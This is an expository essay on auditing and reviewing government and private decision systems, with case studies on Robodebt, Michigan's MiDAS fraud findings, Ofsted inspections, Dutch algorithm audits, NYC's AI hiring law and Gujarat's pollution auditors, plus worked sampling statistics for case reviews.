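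Institutions often resist this step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) found that four Australian agencies had acted unfairly to varying degrees, including by failing to correct large-scale errors on their own initiative and failing to offer an easy way to claim. The employment department took almost ten months to pause its unlawful cancellations after outside lawyers told it about them in September 2023.

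An agency that loses an appeal may not change its behaviour. In 2017 the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging someone's income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the rulings remained unpublished, and the scheme continued for two more years. The home-support agency could do the same by giving the man his eleven hours and leaving everyone else with nine. The law should therefore give the agency a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to either appeal against a ruling or apply it to every similar case, and require the agency to publish which it has done.

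## Judging performance by reviewing cases when there is no benchmark

Even if the home-support agency applied every appeal ruling to all similar cases, it would correct only the kinds of error that somebody had already noticed. A *case review* can find other kinds. Qualified people take a random sample of past cases and decide them again without seeing the original results. A forum can use their answers to estimate how many awards are too low, although the answers are not a benchmark because reviewers make mistakes too.

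### How to run a review

For the home-support agency, a review could work like this:

1. The audit office draws 400 cases at random from the year's 100,000 decisions. If the agency chose the cases, it could choose the tidy files.
2. The office adds extra cases from small groups. If 1,000 applicants have a particular rare condition, a random sample of 400 will include only about four of them.
3. A clerk removes the award and the algorithm's recommendation from each file, because people who see a number tend to stay close to it.
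4. Two experienced assessors from outside the agency separately write down how many hours the person needs, and why.
5. If their figures differ by an hour or more, they discuss the case and record what changed their minds. If they still disagree, a third assessor decides. The clerk keeps the first two figures.
6. The clerk compares the final figure with the award. An award counts as wrongly low if it is at least an hour short, a rule the office sets before anyone opens a file.
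7. The office publishes the error rate for each group, how often the reviewers disagreed, and what they disagreed about.

The file may omit the most important facts, so one reviewer should also visit some applicants soon after the decision and write down a second figure. If the second figure is regularly two hours higher, the questionnaire is probably missing something. The applicant may reveal the award during the visit, which is a good reason to record the figure from the file first.

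If two reviewers each spend half a day on every case, 400 cases take 400 working days, or about a year's work for two full-time staff. This is a small amount of staff time for an agency with 200 caseworkers.

### What a sample of 400 can show

Suppose for now that the reviewers never make a mistake. If 8% of all awards are wrongly low, a sample of 400 should contain about 32 of them, but chance will produce a few more or fewer. The usual 95% margin is

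1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) ≈ 0.027

so most such samples would give a rate between 5.3% and 10.7%. The size of the agency hardly matters, and 400 cases would do almost as well for an agency ten times as large. Halving the margin would take 1,600 cases.

Reviewing more cases from a group makes the estimate of its error rate more precise. Suppose again that 5,000 of the 8,000 errors affect the 20,000 people who live alone, giving them an error rate of 25%, compared with 3.75% for everyone else. A simple random sample would include about 80 people who live alone, and the margin of error on their rate would be 9.5 points. If the office instead draws 200 cases from each group, that margin falls to 6 points. The office must then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, because people who live alone make up half of the sample but only a fifth of applicants. Without weighting, the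 estimate would be about 14% instead of 8% (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 3.75%).

Real reviewers miss some wrong decisions and fault some right ones. Suppose they catch 80% of the wrong decisions and wrongly fault 5% of the right ones. In the simple sample of 400, they would catch about 26 of the 32 wrong awards and wrongly fault about 18 of the other 368. They would report 44 errors, or 11%, when the true rate is 8%. Even careful reviewers overstate the problem here because right decisions far outnumber wrong ones, which gives them more chances to fault a right decision than to miss a wrong one.

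Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + share of right decisions accepted − 1) / (share of wrong decisions caught + share of right decisions accepted − 1)

With these figures, the correction gives (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.75 = 8%. It also widens the margin of error to about 4.1 points, so the audit office could say only that the rate is probably between 4% and 12%.

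The formula requires two numbers that nobody has. The office can't know how often reviewers wrongly fault right decisions without knowing which decisions were right, which is what the reviews are meant to find out. It has to guess, and the result depends heavily on the guess. A reported error rate of 11% implies a true rate of 10.4% if reviewers wrongly fault 3% of right decisions, but only 4.2% if they wrongly fault 8%.

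In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals. The reviewers' ratings suggested that better care might have prevented about 23% of the deaths. After allowing for how ill the patients were and how much reviewers varied, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months or more in good cognitive health with better care. The second figure is lower partly because the question was stricter, but reporting the first figure alone would have badly misled readers.

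The audit office can test its reviewers by slipping files with a planted mistake, such as a missing page about someone's dementia, into their caseload. It can also give a reviewer the same case twice, months apart. Planted mistakes are probably easier to catch than real ones, so the first test will overstate how well reviewers catch real mistakes. The second measures only how consistent they are. The office should therefore publish a range of corrected rates, with the assumptions behind each.

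It should also publish the average difference in hours between the reviewers' figures and the awards, because random mistakes in both directions tend to cancel out. If a quarter of the people who live alone get two hours too few, the group's average shortfall is half an hour. With 200 cases, the office could detect that shortfall even if a reviewer's figure is typically off by two hours, because the margin of error on the average would be about 0.3 hours.

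### What agreement between reviewers shows

An agency that publishes a review will probably point out that its reviewers agreed in most cases, but two reviewers who accept most files will often agree by chance. If each faulted 11% of files at random, they would agree about 80% of the time. The reviewers in the example agree 89% of the time if they make their mistakes independently, which is only about nine percentage points more than chance.

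In the sample of 400, both reviewers would fault about 21 awards, nearly all of which really are too low. They would disagree about another 45, of which around 10 are too low. Nearly a third of the errors are therefore in the disputed cases, so the written reasons from step 5 are important.

Agreement can rise as reviewers get worse. Suppose that both reviewers learned from the same manual and accept every award to someone who lives alone. They then miss all 5,000 errors in those awards across the agency, and the error rate they report falls to 6.25%. If the audit office applies the same correction as before, it will announce a true error rate of 1.7%, about a fifth of the real figure. The reviewers' agreement rises to about 92% because they no longer disagree about these awards. Reviewers should therefore come from different backgrounds, for example a nurse and a social worker, even though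 they will disagree more.

Two reviewers can disagree about a case without either making a mistake. One may subtract the hours that a daughter already provides, while the other thinks the law shouldn't rely on her. More training won't settle a dispute about what home support is for, so the audit office should refer it to the minister.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan reviewed automated decisions on a much larger scale, but only after they had caused harm. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system that looked for fraud by people claiming benefits and often decided by itself that they were guilty. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a fault in importing data left the system without all the information it needed.

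The state first re-examined 22,427 cases together with the US Department of Labor, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). As Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) describes, Congressman Sander Levin then called for a review of every case that the system had decided automatically. The agency went further and included cases in which its staff had taken part. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed:

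| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency reversed 43,928 fraud findings in total and began refunding $20.8 million, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases from the same period, about 7% of the total, so most of those wrongly accused would have stayed on record as fraudsters if the agency had waited for them to appeal.

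Most of them had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The review asked first whether someone had been overpaid and then whether they had intended fraud. Someone who hears only that 70% of findings were wrong might think these people owed nothing. The lower error rate in cases where an investigator took part is encouraging for human checks but doesn't prove that they worked, since the agency may have sent its investigators different kinds of cases.

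The case review's design had weaknesses. The agency judged its own findings, and in its announcement it did not report using a second reviewer or trying to hide the original result from reviewers. The review covered only cases in which the system had found fraud, so it could not estimate how much fraud the system had missed. The first batch was also not a random sample, and applying its 93% error rate to all 62,784 cases would have overestimated the number of wrong findings by more than 14,000.

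The delay was worse. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) notes that the agency had stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. But it did not finish the review until August 2017, almost four years after the system started. The state could have found the problem in the first few months by reviewing a random sample of 400 early findings. With a true reversal rate of 70%, the sample's margin of error would have been about 4.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to justify switching off such a system.

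### England's school inspectors

Inspection is an older form of organised judgement. England has had government school inspectors since 1839, and its present inspectorate, Ofsted, since 1992. Inspectors watch lessons, question staff and talk to pupils because exam results leave out much of what a school does. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) accepts that inspectors would agree more often if they only asked a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, but argues that most people would think this a poor way to judge education.

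In 2015/16 Ofsted tested how often inspectors agree by sending two of them to the same primary school on the same day. Each decided separately whether the school was still good or needed a fuller inspection. Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) found that they agreed at 22 of 24 schools. By chance they would have agreed at only about half, because they judged nearly as many schools to need a fuller inspection as to be still good.

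This is a good result, but the test covered only 24 schools, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 99%. Ofsted itself said that the study tested whether inspectors agree (reliability), not whether they are right (validity). It was also difficult to keep the inspectors apart. In an earlier pilot at seven schools, some pairs talked frequently and two gave a single shared verdict, according to Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently*.

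All the schools in the test already had a "good" rating, and the inspectors were senior staff. In *Ofsted reform should focus on inspection reliability first*, Sims points out that nobody had run the same test on "inadequate" verdicts, which can lead to a school closing or a head losing their job. In *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?*, Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2023) analysed more than 30,000 inspections and found indirect evidence of a problem. Just under 6% of primary inspections led by women ended in "inadequate", compared with 4.5% of those led by men, and the pattern remained when they compared schools with similar results, pupils and earlier ratings. Permanent inspectors were also harsher than freelance ones. Some hidden difference between the schools might explain this, and the data can't show whether the harsher or the more lenient inspectors were wrong.

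Until September 2024, Ofsted gave each state school a single overall grade, from "outstanding" to "inadequate". At Caversham Primary School in Reading, inspectors judged the teaching and behaviour good but found failings in leadership and safeguarding, so they graded the school "inadequate" overall. The head, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, and a coroner ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death. A single grade also hides differences between institutions. FE News' *From Here to Maturity?*, an opinion piece about colleges, says that more than 70% of providers received the same grade, so a college near the bottom could get the same grade as one near the top.

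In November 2025 Ofsted introduced report cards, which grade schools in six core areas on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Separate grades should give more information, but Tes' *Revealed* (2026) found that only 5% of schools had both strengths and weaknesses on their cards. Good heads may improve everything at once, the areas may overlap, or inspectors may form one general impression and grade every area accordingly.

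The written explanations also have problems. In *Our game of guess the grade was more baffling than we hoped*, Lyons, a former inspector, describes reading a glowing account of one school's leadership and being unable to work out why it had received only the middle grade. *Alarm over 'generic' wording in 12 Ofsted report cards* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) describes a 71-word paragraph that appeared in the reports of 12 very different schools. Ofsted replied that the schools' next steps would naturally be similar because all 12 had high grades, but promised more specific wording.

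School leaders seem to see some value in the new cards. In a survey for Ofsted, 81% of providers said their card accurately described what it was like to be a pupil or child there. However, Richards and Norris note in *An Alternative Interim Report on School Inspection* that only 253 of the responses came from schools. Inspected schools also can't confirm that another team would have given them the same grades. Ofsted is now piloting a service in which an outside reviewer can read the full evidence behind a disputed inspection, though the reviewer can only recommend that Ofsted look again.

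The home-support agency's error rate could easily become another such grade. If parliament dismissed the director whenever the corrected rate exceeded 10%, then with a true rate of 8% and a sample of 400, she would lose her job by chance about one year in six. She would also have a strong reason to find lenient reviewers. The committee would do better to use the rate to choose its questions and to hold the director to account for her answers.

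### When consistency is worth more

Like inspectors, judges and benefit examiners can reach different decisions on similar cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Maestas, Mullen and Strand estimated in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013) that about 23% of applicants for American disability insurance could be accepted or rejected depending on which examiner handled the claim.

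That is a serious objection to letting one person decide someone's award. It is less serious for a review of 400 cases, where no single reviewer determines the result and the audit office can measure how much reviewers differ. Reviewers also can't deprive anyone of help if their findings are used only to raise awards and question the agency.

Software that is consistently wrong may still make better decisions than people do. Suppose that caseworkers' awards are right on average but typically miss by two hours in either direction, while an algorithm gives everyone one hour too little. If harm grows with the square of the error, the average harm is 4 with the caseworkers and 1 with the algorithm. Once a case review has found the algorithm's error, the agency can also correct it by adding an hour to every award. But if the algorithm is accurate for most people and gives those who live alone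 three hours too little, the harm to people living alone is 9, and they would be better off with the caseworkers.

Research on prediction mostly favours the software. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and that experts were clearly better in only a few studies. But researchers in those studies could compare each prediction with what later happened. The home-support agency can't, so it doesn't know whether its caseworkers' differences reflect knowledge or random variation.

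An agency could test whether caseworkers' discretion is useful by having two of them decide the same 100 applications from the file, then visit the applicants separately and decide again. If their decisions are closer after the visits, they are probably seeing something real that the form leaves out, and the agency should protect their power to override the algorithm. If the visits make no difference or increase the disagreement, the case for the algorithm is stronger. It is strongest for simple rules, such as whether someone is old enough to qualify, where discretion only adds mistakes.

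### Following people after the decision

Reviewers judge what a person needs but don't find out how the person copes, so someone should phone or visit the people in the sample after about three months, including those the agency refused. The interviewer should ask about specific events, such as how many baths they had last week or whether they went to bed early because nobody could help them later. Asking whether people are satisfied is less useful, because someone who depends on the agency may be afraid to complain, and someone who has never had enough help may not expect any more.

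The audit office could follow 60 people for two years, with their consent, using hospital and care-home records and yearly visits. It should choose some whose awards both reviewers faulted, some whose awards they disagreed about, and some whose awards both accepted. If the people with accepted awards keep ending up in hospital because nobody was there to help them, the reviewers have missed something and the office should change how they judge awards.

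Sixty people are far too few to estimate how many falls the algorithm causes, but reviewing their cases can show how harm comes about. The office might find, for instance, that a man stopped taking his tablets after his carer's visits became too short to include help with them. It could then search the agency's 100,000 records for other people with short visits and complicated medication. The office also has to record who dropped out and why, since the hardest people to reach may be those who died or moved into residential care.

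Tracking what happens to people raises an ethical problem. If reviewers find that a woman gets two hours too few, the agency owes her those hours and can't withhold them to see whether she falls. Once she gets them, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Approving some refused requests at random, as a lottery could do for Medicare's WISeR programme, would give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Without a lottery, the office can compare how she managed before and after the correction, although her health may also have changed.

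## Auditing the institution on the public's behalf

Most countries already have a body that could run a case review from outside the agency: a *national audit office*, which examines government departments and agencies and reports to the legislature. These offices check accounts, and most also carry out *performance audits* to assess whether a programme is well run and does what it is meant to do. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, describes how his office checks each year what Dutch ministers report about spending, management and policy results.

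An audit office is independent when the government it criticises can't easily punish it. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, so the government can't use reappointment as a reward, and it can't end the term early without a vote of both houses of parliament. An office also has to be able to choose its own subjects, see whatever files it needs and publish when it is ready. Control of the budget matters too, because a finance minister who can't dismiss the auditor may still be able to cut her funding and force her to lay off her data specialists.

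An ombudsman usually begins with a complaint, a court needs someone to bring a case, and a regulator enforces a particular set of rules, such as data protection law. An audit office can begin without a complaint, which matters because few of the 8,000 ever make one. These roles can overlap. Australia's Ombudsman, for example, investigated the whole aged-care assessment system, not just single complaints. A court can overturn an award and many regulators can impose fines, but the Netherlands Court of Audit, despite its name, can only report and recommend.

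### An audit from start to finish

Auditors first need a legal mandate that covers the agency and anyone who runs software for it. Then they choose what to examine. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit picked systems that were in use, affected citizens or businesses, carried a high risk and came from different areas of government. They ranged from software that sends traffic fines to the right address to a police system that forecasts where incidents are likely. Because the court looked for risky systems, its results don't show what share of all Dutch government algorithms are sound.

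Auditors also need *criteria*, the standards they use to judge what they find. The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit consulted many government organisations and wrote its own for *Understanding algorithms* (2021). Audit offices elsewhere also had little guidance, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*. Consultation makes it harder for agencies to dismiss the criteria later, but it also gives them a chance to weaken the criteria.

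Auditors need access to data, code and staff. For home support, that would mean the stored answers, working copies of the current and earlier software, and private conversations with caseworkers. Code is of little use without data. The company behind ShotSpotter, which uses street microphones to alert American police to gunshots, offered the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) a confidential look at its source code but none of its data. The ACLU declined, partly because code alone would not settle the matter (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, *Making Algorithms Public*, 2024).

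Three of the nine systems the Dutch auditors tested met all the basic requirements. Six of the organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police had not checked their forecasting system for bias. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the algorithm worked correctly.

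The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists a system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive among the three that passed. The pass meant that the system met the Court's requirements, but it did not establish that the system turned down the right drivers. The Court also warned that switching an algorithm off carries risks. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off its algorithm for personal budget applications, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

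The agency normally sees a draft, corrects factual mistakes and writes a reply, which the audit office can publish along with its own answer. *Understanding algorithms*, for example, has a chapter with the state secretary's response and the Court's afterword.

The office sent the 2022 audit to both houses of parliament with its yearly audit of ministries. The state secretary for digitisation acted at once and planned to work with the organisations concerned to address the faults. The office called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because those responses seemed at odds with the state secretary's intentions.

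A parliamentary hearing can put pressure on an agency that auditors cannot, because members can ask the agency's head why nothing has changed and ask again the following year. But an audit's findings have to reach a body with authority over the agency. In 2021 Rotterdam's municipal audit office warned that a welfare-fraud model might be using gender and neighbourhood. When a member of the national parliament asked the minister about such algorithms, the minister declined to order a central investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for their own, according to the trade magazine Compact.

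Auditors should return later to see what has changed. By October 2024 the Dutch government was using or had tested 433 AI systems. The Court of Audit found that about half had no proper risk assessment and only 5% were in the official register, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). In July 2024, Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported that the privacy regulator had complained that "very little has changed" since an inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office had used algorithms to look for fraud. Neither article covers whether the nine audited systems improved, but together they suggest that auditing nine agencies didn't lead the rest of government to fix its own systems.

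### What auditors can check without a benchmark

Auditors can do all this without a list of correct awards. In home support, they could answer six questions from records, software and interviews.

| Question | What the auditors compare | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Is the process lawful? | Daily practice with the statute | The law says that caseworkers decide, but managers tell them not to depart from the recommendation |
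| Does the software pursue the stated aim? | The coded objective with the aim in the law | The law promises enough help to live safely, but the software matches past hours within the budget |
| What supports the assumptions? | The designers' claims with their evidence | Nobody tested whether past awards were adequate |
| Who controls changes? | Each new version with its approval | The minister approved a 2% saving but never learned who would bear it |
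| What happens to complaints? | Complaints with later corrections | Staff answered 312 complaints one at a time and never looked for a common cause |
| Did anyone act on warnings? | Caseworkers' notes with the minutes of management meetings | 600 notes mention people with nobody to help them bathe, but managers never discussed them |

Changes are much easier to check in software than across 200 caseworkers. For example, auditors can run versions 4.1 and 4.2 on the same stored answers to see who lost hours in January's 2% cut. If the average award was 11 hours a week and the cut was shared equally, each person lost about 13 minutes a week. If it fell entirely on the fifth of applicants who live alone, they lost more than an hour each on average. Auditors can report this, and ask whether the minister knew, without knowing how many hours anybody should get.

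These checks can't replace a case review. An agency might pass all six and still give people too little, because it relied on a respectable study that was wrong. Failing a check doesn't prove that anyone got the wrong amount either.

National audit offices have recently examined controls of this kind. In early 2025 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) judged the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI only partly effective, and found that most of the models in use had no completed data ethics assessment. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* describes a possible next audit, which would cover the system whose algorithm the Ombudsman criticised. If it goes ahead, the evidence for the algorithm's points would be especially valuable to examine, because the Ombudsman did not test the results.

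### New York's hiring law

An audit office can also examine another overseer. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits the state and its cities, reported on how New York City enforced Local Law 144. Since July 2023 this law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent *bias audit* every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.8. Employers must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum.

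Researchers had already found little sign of compliance. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because outsiders can't see how an employer uses a tool's score. The law covers a tool only if the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions.

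New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, mostly by waiting for complaints. The state comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's helpline. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

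The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and public posting. One company can have several violations, so these may involve fewer than 17 companies. The difference still casts doubt on the department's reviews, in which staff neither followed their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Reviewers without technical help can easily end up checking only that a document exists.

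The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but that isn't reassuring, because most of the test calls failed to reach it. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. However, it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, saying that it relies on complaints because its resources are limited. Those proposals were probably the most important, since candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. *Null Compliance* says the department has no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement.

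Better enforcement would still leave a gap in what the bias audits cover. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether a bias audit examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A tool could select men and women at equal rates while managers reject most of the women it selected. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks on governance and risk to the statistics. These checks would help auditors notice such problems, but the law does not require them. The comptroller's audit shows how poorly the city enforced the law but provides little evidence of whether the law has reduced discrimination.

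The comptroller also followed up a 2023 audit of the city's own use of AI, which had found that the city lacked an effective framework for governing it (City & State, 2023). According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city had only partly carried out his recommendations by April 2026. It had a definition of AI, a steering committee and a way to assess risks. But some of the assessments were voluntary and agencies reported their own tools, so the inventory was still incomplete. The city replied that its latest yearly list contained a record number of tools, though that doesn't show how many are missing. City law also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June. In July City Hall said that it had budgeted for six positions, but by late August it had announced nothing more about the office's work.

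### Does public audit change what officials do?

Some of the best evidence comes from road building. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. Some villages, chosen at random, were told before building began that government auditors would definitely come. In the others, the chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so dishonest officials risked public shame even without prosecution.

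Engineers later dug samples from each finished road and estimated what the materials and labour had cost. Olken counted the difference between their estimate and the village's reported costs as missing spending. Missing spending averaged roughly 28% in villages without a promised audit and just under 20% in those with one. *Monitoring Corruption* estimates that the audits saved more than they cost.

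But nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. Olken suggests this may be because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom had evidence that would prove a crime. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some may have replaced theft with favours.

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending themselves. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for their spending, and in others it also gave out anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither measure had a significant effect on missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which workers had a strong personal reason to check, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up about three-quarters of the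 cost. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out and village officials had no control over who got them.

Home support may well divide in a similar way. People notice when a carer doesn't turn up, but no single applicant gains much from studying how the algorithm weights different kinds of error. Auditors should therefore have someone other than the agency ask users about missed visits, and should examine the software themselves.

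Brazil ran a much larger programme, which chose municipalities by lottery and audited their use of federal money. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* reports 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. That 8% is a relative reduction, whereas Olken's 8 percentage points amount to a relative reduction of nearly 30%. Olken measured how officials respond to an audit they know is coming, while Avis and colleagues measured the effect that remains after an audit is over. In their model, most of the reduction comes from officials' greater fear of consequences other than losing votes.

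Neither result transfers directly to the 8,000. An official who steals knows it, and may stop if he expects to be caught. The designers of the home-support algorithm don't know that it gives too little to people who live alone, so expecting an audit wouldn't lead them to correct it. Nor can anyone find the right number of hours by physical inspection, as engineers can find out what a road contains by digging it up.

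An upcoming audit could give the agency a reason to look for its own errors first. The audit office should announce that it will review cases and compare groups of applicants, without revealing which cases it will draw. If it announces only a check of procedures, the agency will probably improve its paperwork without changing its awards.

Auditors can find harm that involves no missing money if they look at what happened to people. The same comptroller's office examined 75 of about 8,000 cases in a New York City programme that pays rent for people at risk of homelessness. Its staff found homes with mould, rats and defective window guards, according to amNewYork's *State audit faults oversight of homeless program vouchers*. In 30 of the 75 cases, they found no evidence that anyone had verified the tenant's income. Checking only the forms would have revealed the missing income checks but not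 the condition of the homes. Housing rules gave the auditors a standard for an unsafe home. In home support, the closest substitute for such a standard is a visit from an independent assessor.

### Opening a dispute or closing it

Most audits try to establish whether a system meets a standard. Geiger and colleagues argue that this works badly when people disagree about the standard, or about whether the institution should use the system at all. They borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between *matters of fact*, which an investigation can settle, and *matters of concern*, where people also dispute what the question is. If auditors treat a matter of concern as a matter of fact, the system passes and its critics are expected to drop their objections.

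In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The systems were least accurate for women with darker skin. The companies didn't contest the results, and two years later a second audit found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups. This was a clear success for an audit of accuracy, but better accuracy doesn't answer critics of police surveillance, who worried that police could use even accurate systems mostly in minority neighbourhoods.

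There was a similar dispute over ShotSpotter. A 2021 study of police records found that over 21 months, 86% of police responses to its alerts ended with no reported crime. According to a critique the company commissioned, a gun crime could have happened even if officers filed no report. That may be true, but it doesn't address the residents' worry that the alerts bring too many police to their streets. Geiger and colleagues consider such audits useful even when they settle nothing, because they give people information and an occasion to organise.

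Auditors shouldn't treat every question about an algorithm as unsettled, because an agency could use that to excuse a faulty one. Arkansas's software miscalculated care hours for people with cerebral palsy, and an auditor who finds an error like that should call it an error and tell the agency to correct it. Auditors also have no mandate to make policy. British law doesn't entitle the National Audit Office to question the merits of policy objectives, and an office that took sides would soon lose the trust of some of the parties it reports to.

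An audit office can respect both concerns by separating its findings from the choices still to be made. In home support, it could report as a finding that version 4.2 of the algorithm cut support for people who live alone by an average of more than an hour, and that no minister had approved this. The auditors can also calculate how many people each setting of the algorithm would affect and what it would cost, but the minister still chooses the setting.

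The office should also list what it did not examine. Academics who audited Pymetrics' hiring software agreed the scope with the company and did not judge whether its games were a sensible way to choose employees. Pymetrics then advertised itself as independently audited. The home-support agency could do the same with a narrow audit of its data security. The parliamentary committee should therefore hear from people who use the service as well as from the director, and ask them what the auditors left out.

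## Holding private operators and AI developers to account

Suppose parliament pays a company to take over the whole home-support service, including the algorithm, the caseworkers and the 8,000 wrongly low awards. Voters can occasionally punish a government for neglecting people, but they can't remove a company's directors, who answer to shareholders. The test results may now be trade secrets. Unlike an unhappy restaurant customer, the man with nine hours a week can't switch to a competitor.

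A good contract can fix some of this by giving the public audit office the same access it would have to an agency, and by letting the government end the arrangement, as Medicare can with the companies that run WISeR. Social networks and AI developers are harder to hold to account because they don't need a government contract to operate. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring or encouraging private audits, and the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

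Suppose an audit firm earns a profit of £100,000 a year from the home-support company and expects to keep the work for five more years. A critical report could cost it £500,000. A false but flattering report costs it nothing unless somebody finds out. If the chance of that is 2% and the penalty is £5 million, the expected cost is £100,000, so the firm is better off flattering the company. If a second team rechecks a fifth of all audits and always spots a false one, the expected cost rises to £1 million, which is more than the firm could lose by being honest. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but they would tend to lose clients to those who weren't.

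### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required private audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Auditors measured each plant's emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements.

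Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which worked as follows:

1. The researchers gave each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. This was nearly twice the usual price and enough to pay for the measurements.
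3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also visited some plants that were still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, where few would attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%.

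Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted 28% less, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group make the estimate less certain. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank by a third to a half.

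The plants had reason to care about accurate reports because the regulator punished serious offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. It had been much less interested in the audits. Harvard Kennedy School (2016) describes how manufacturers asked the Gujarat High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator never used them. In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on them.

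### What to copy from Gujarat

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but other things may have changed that year.

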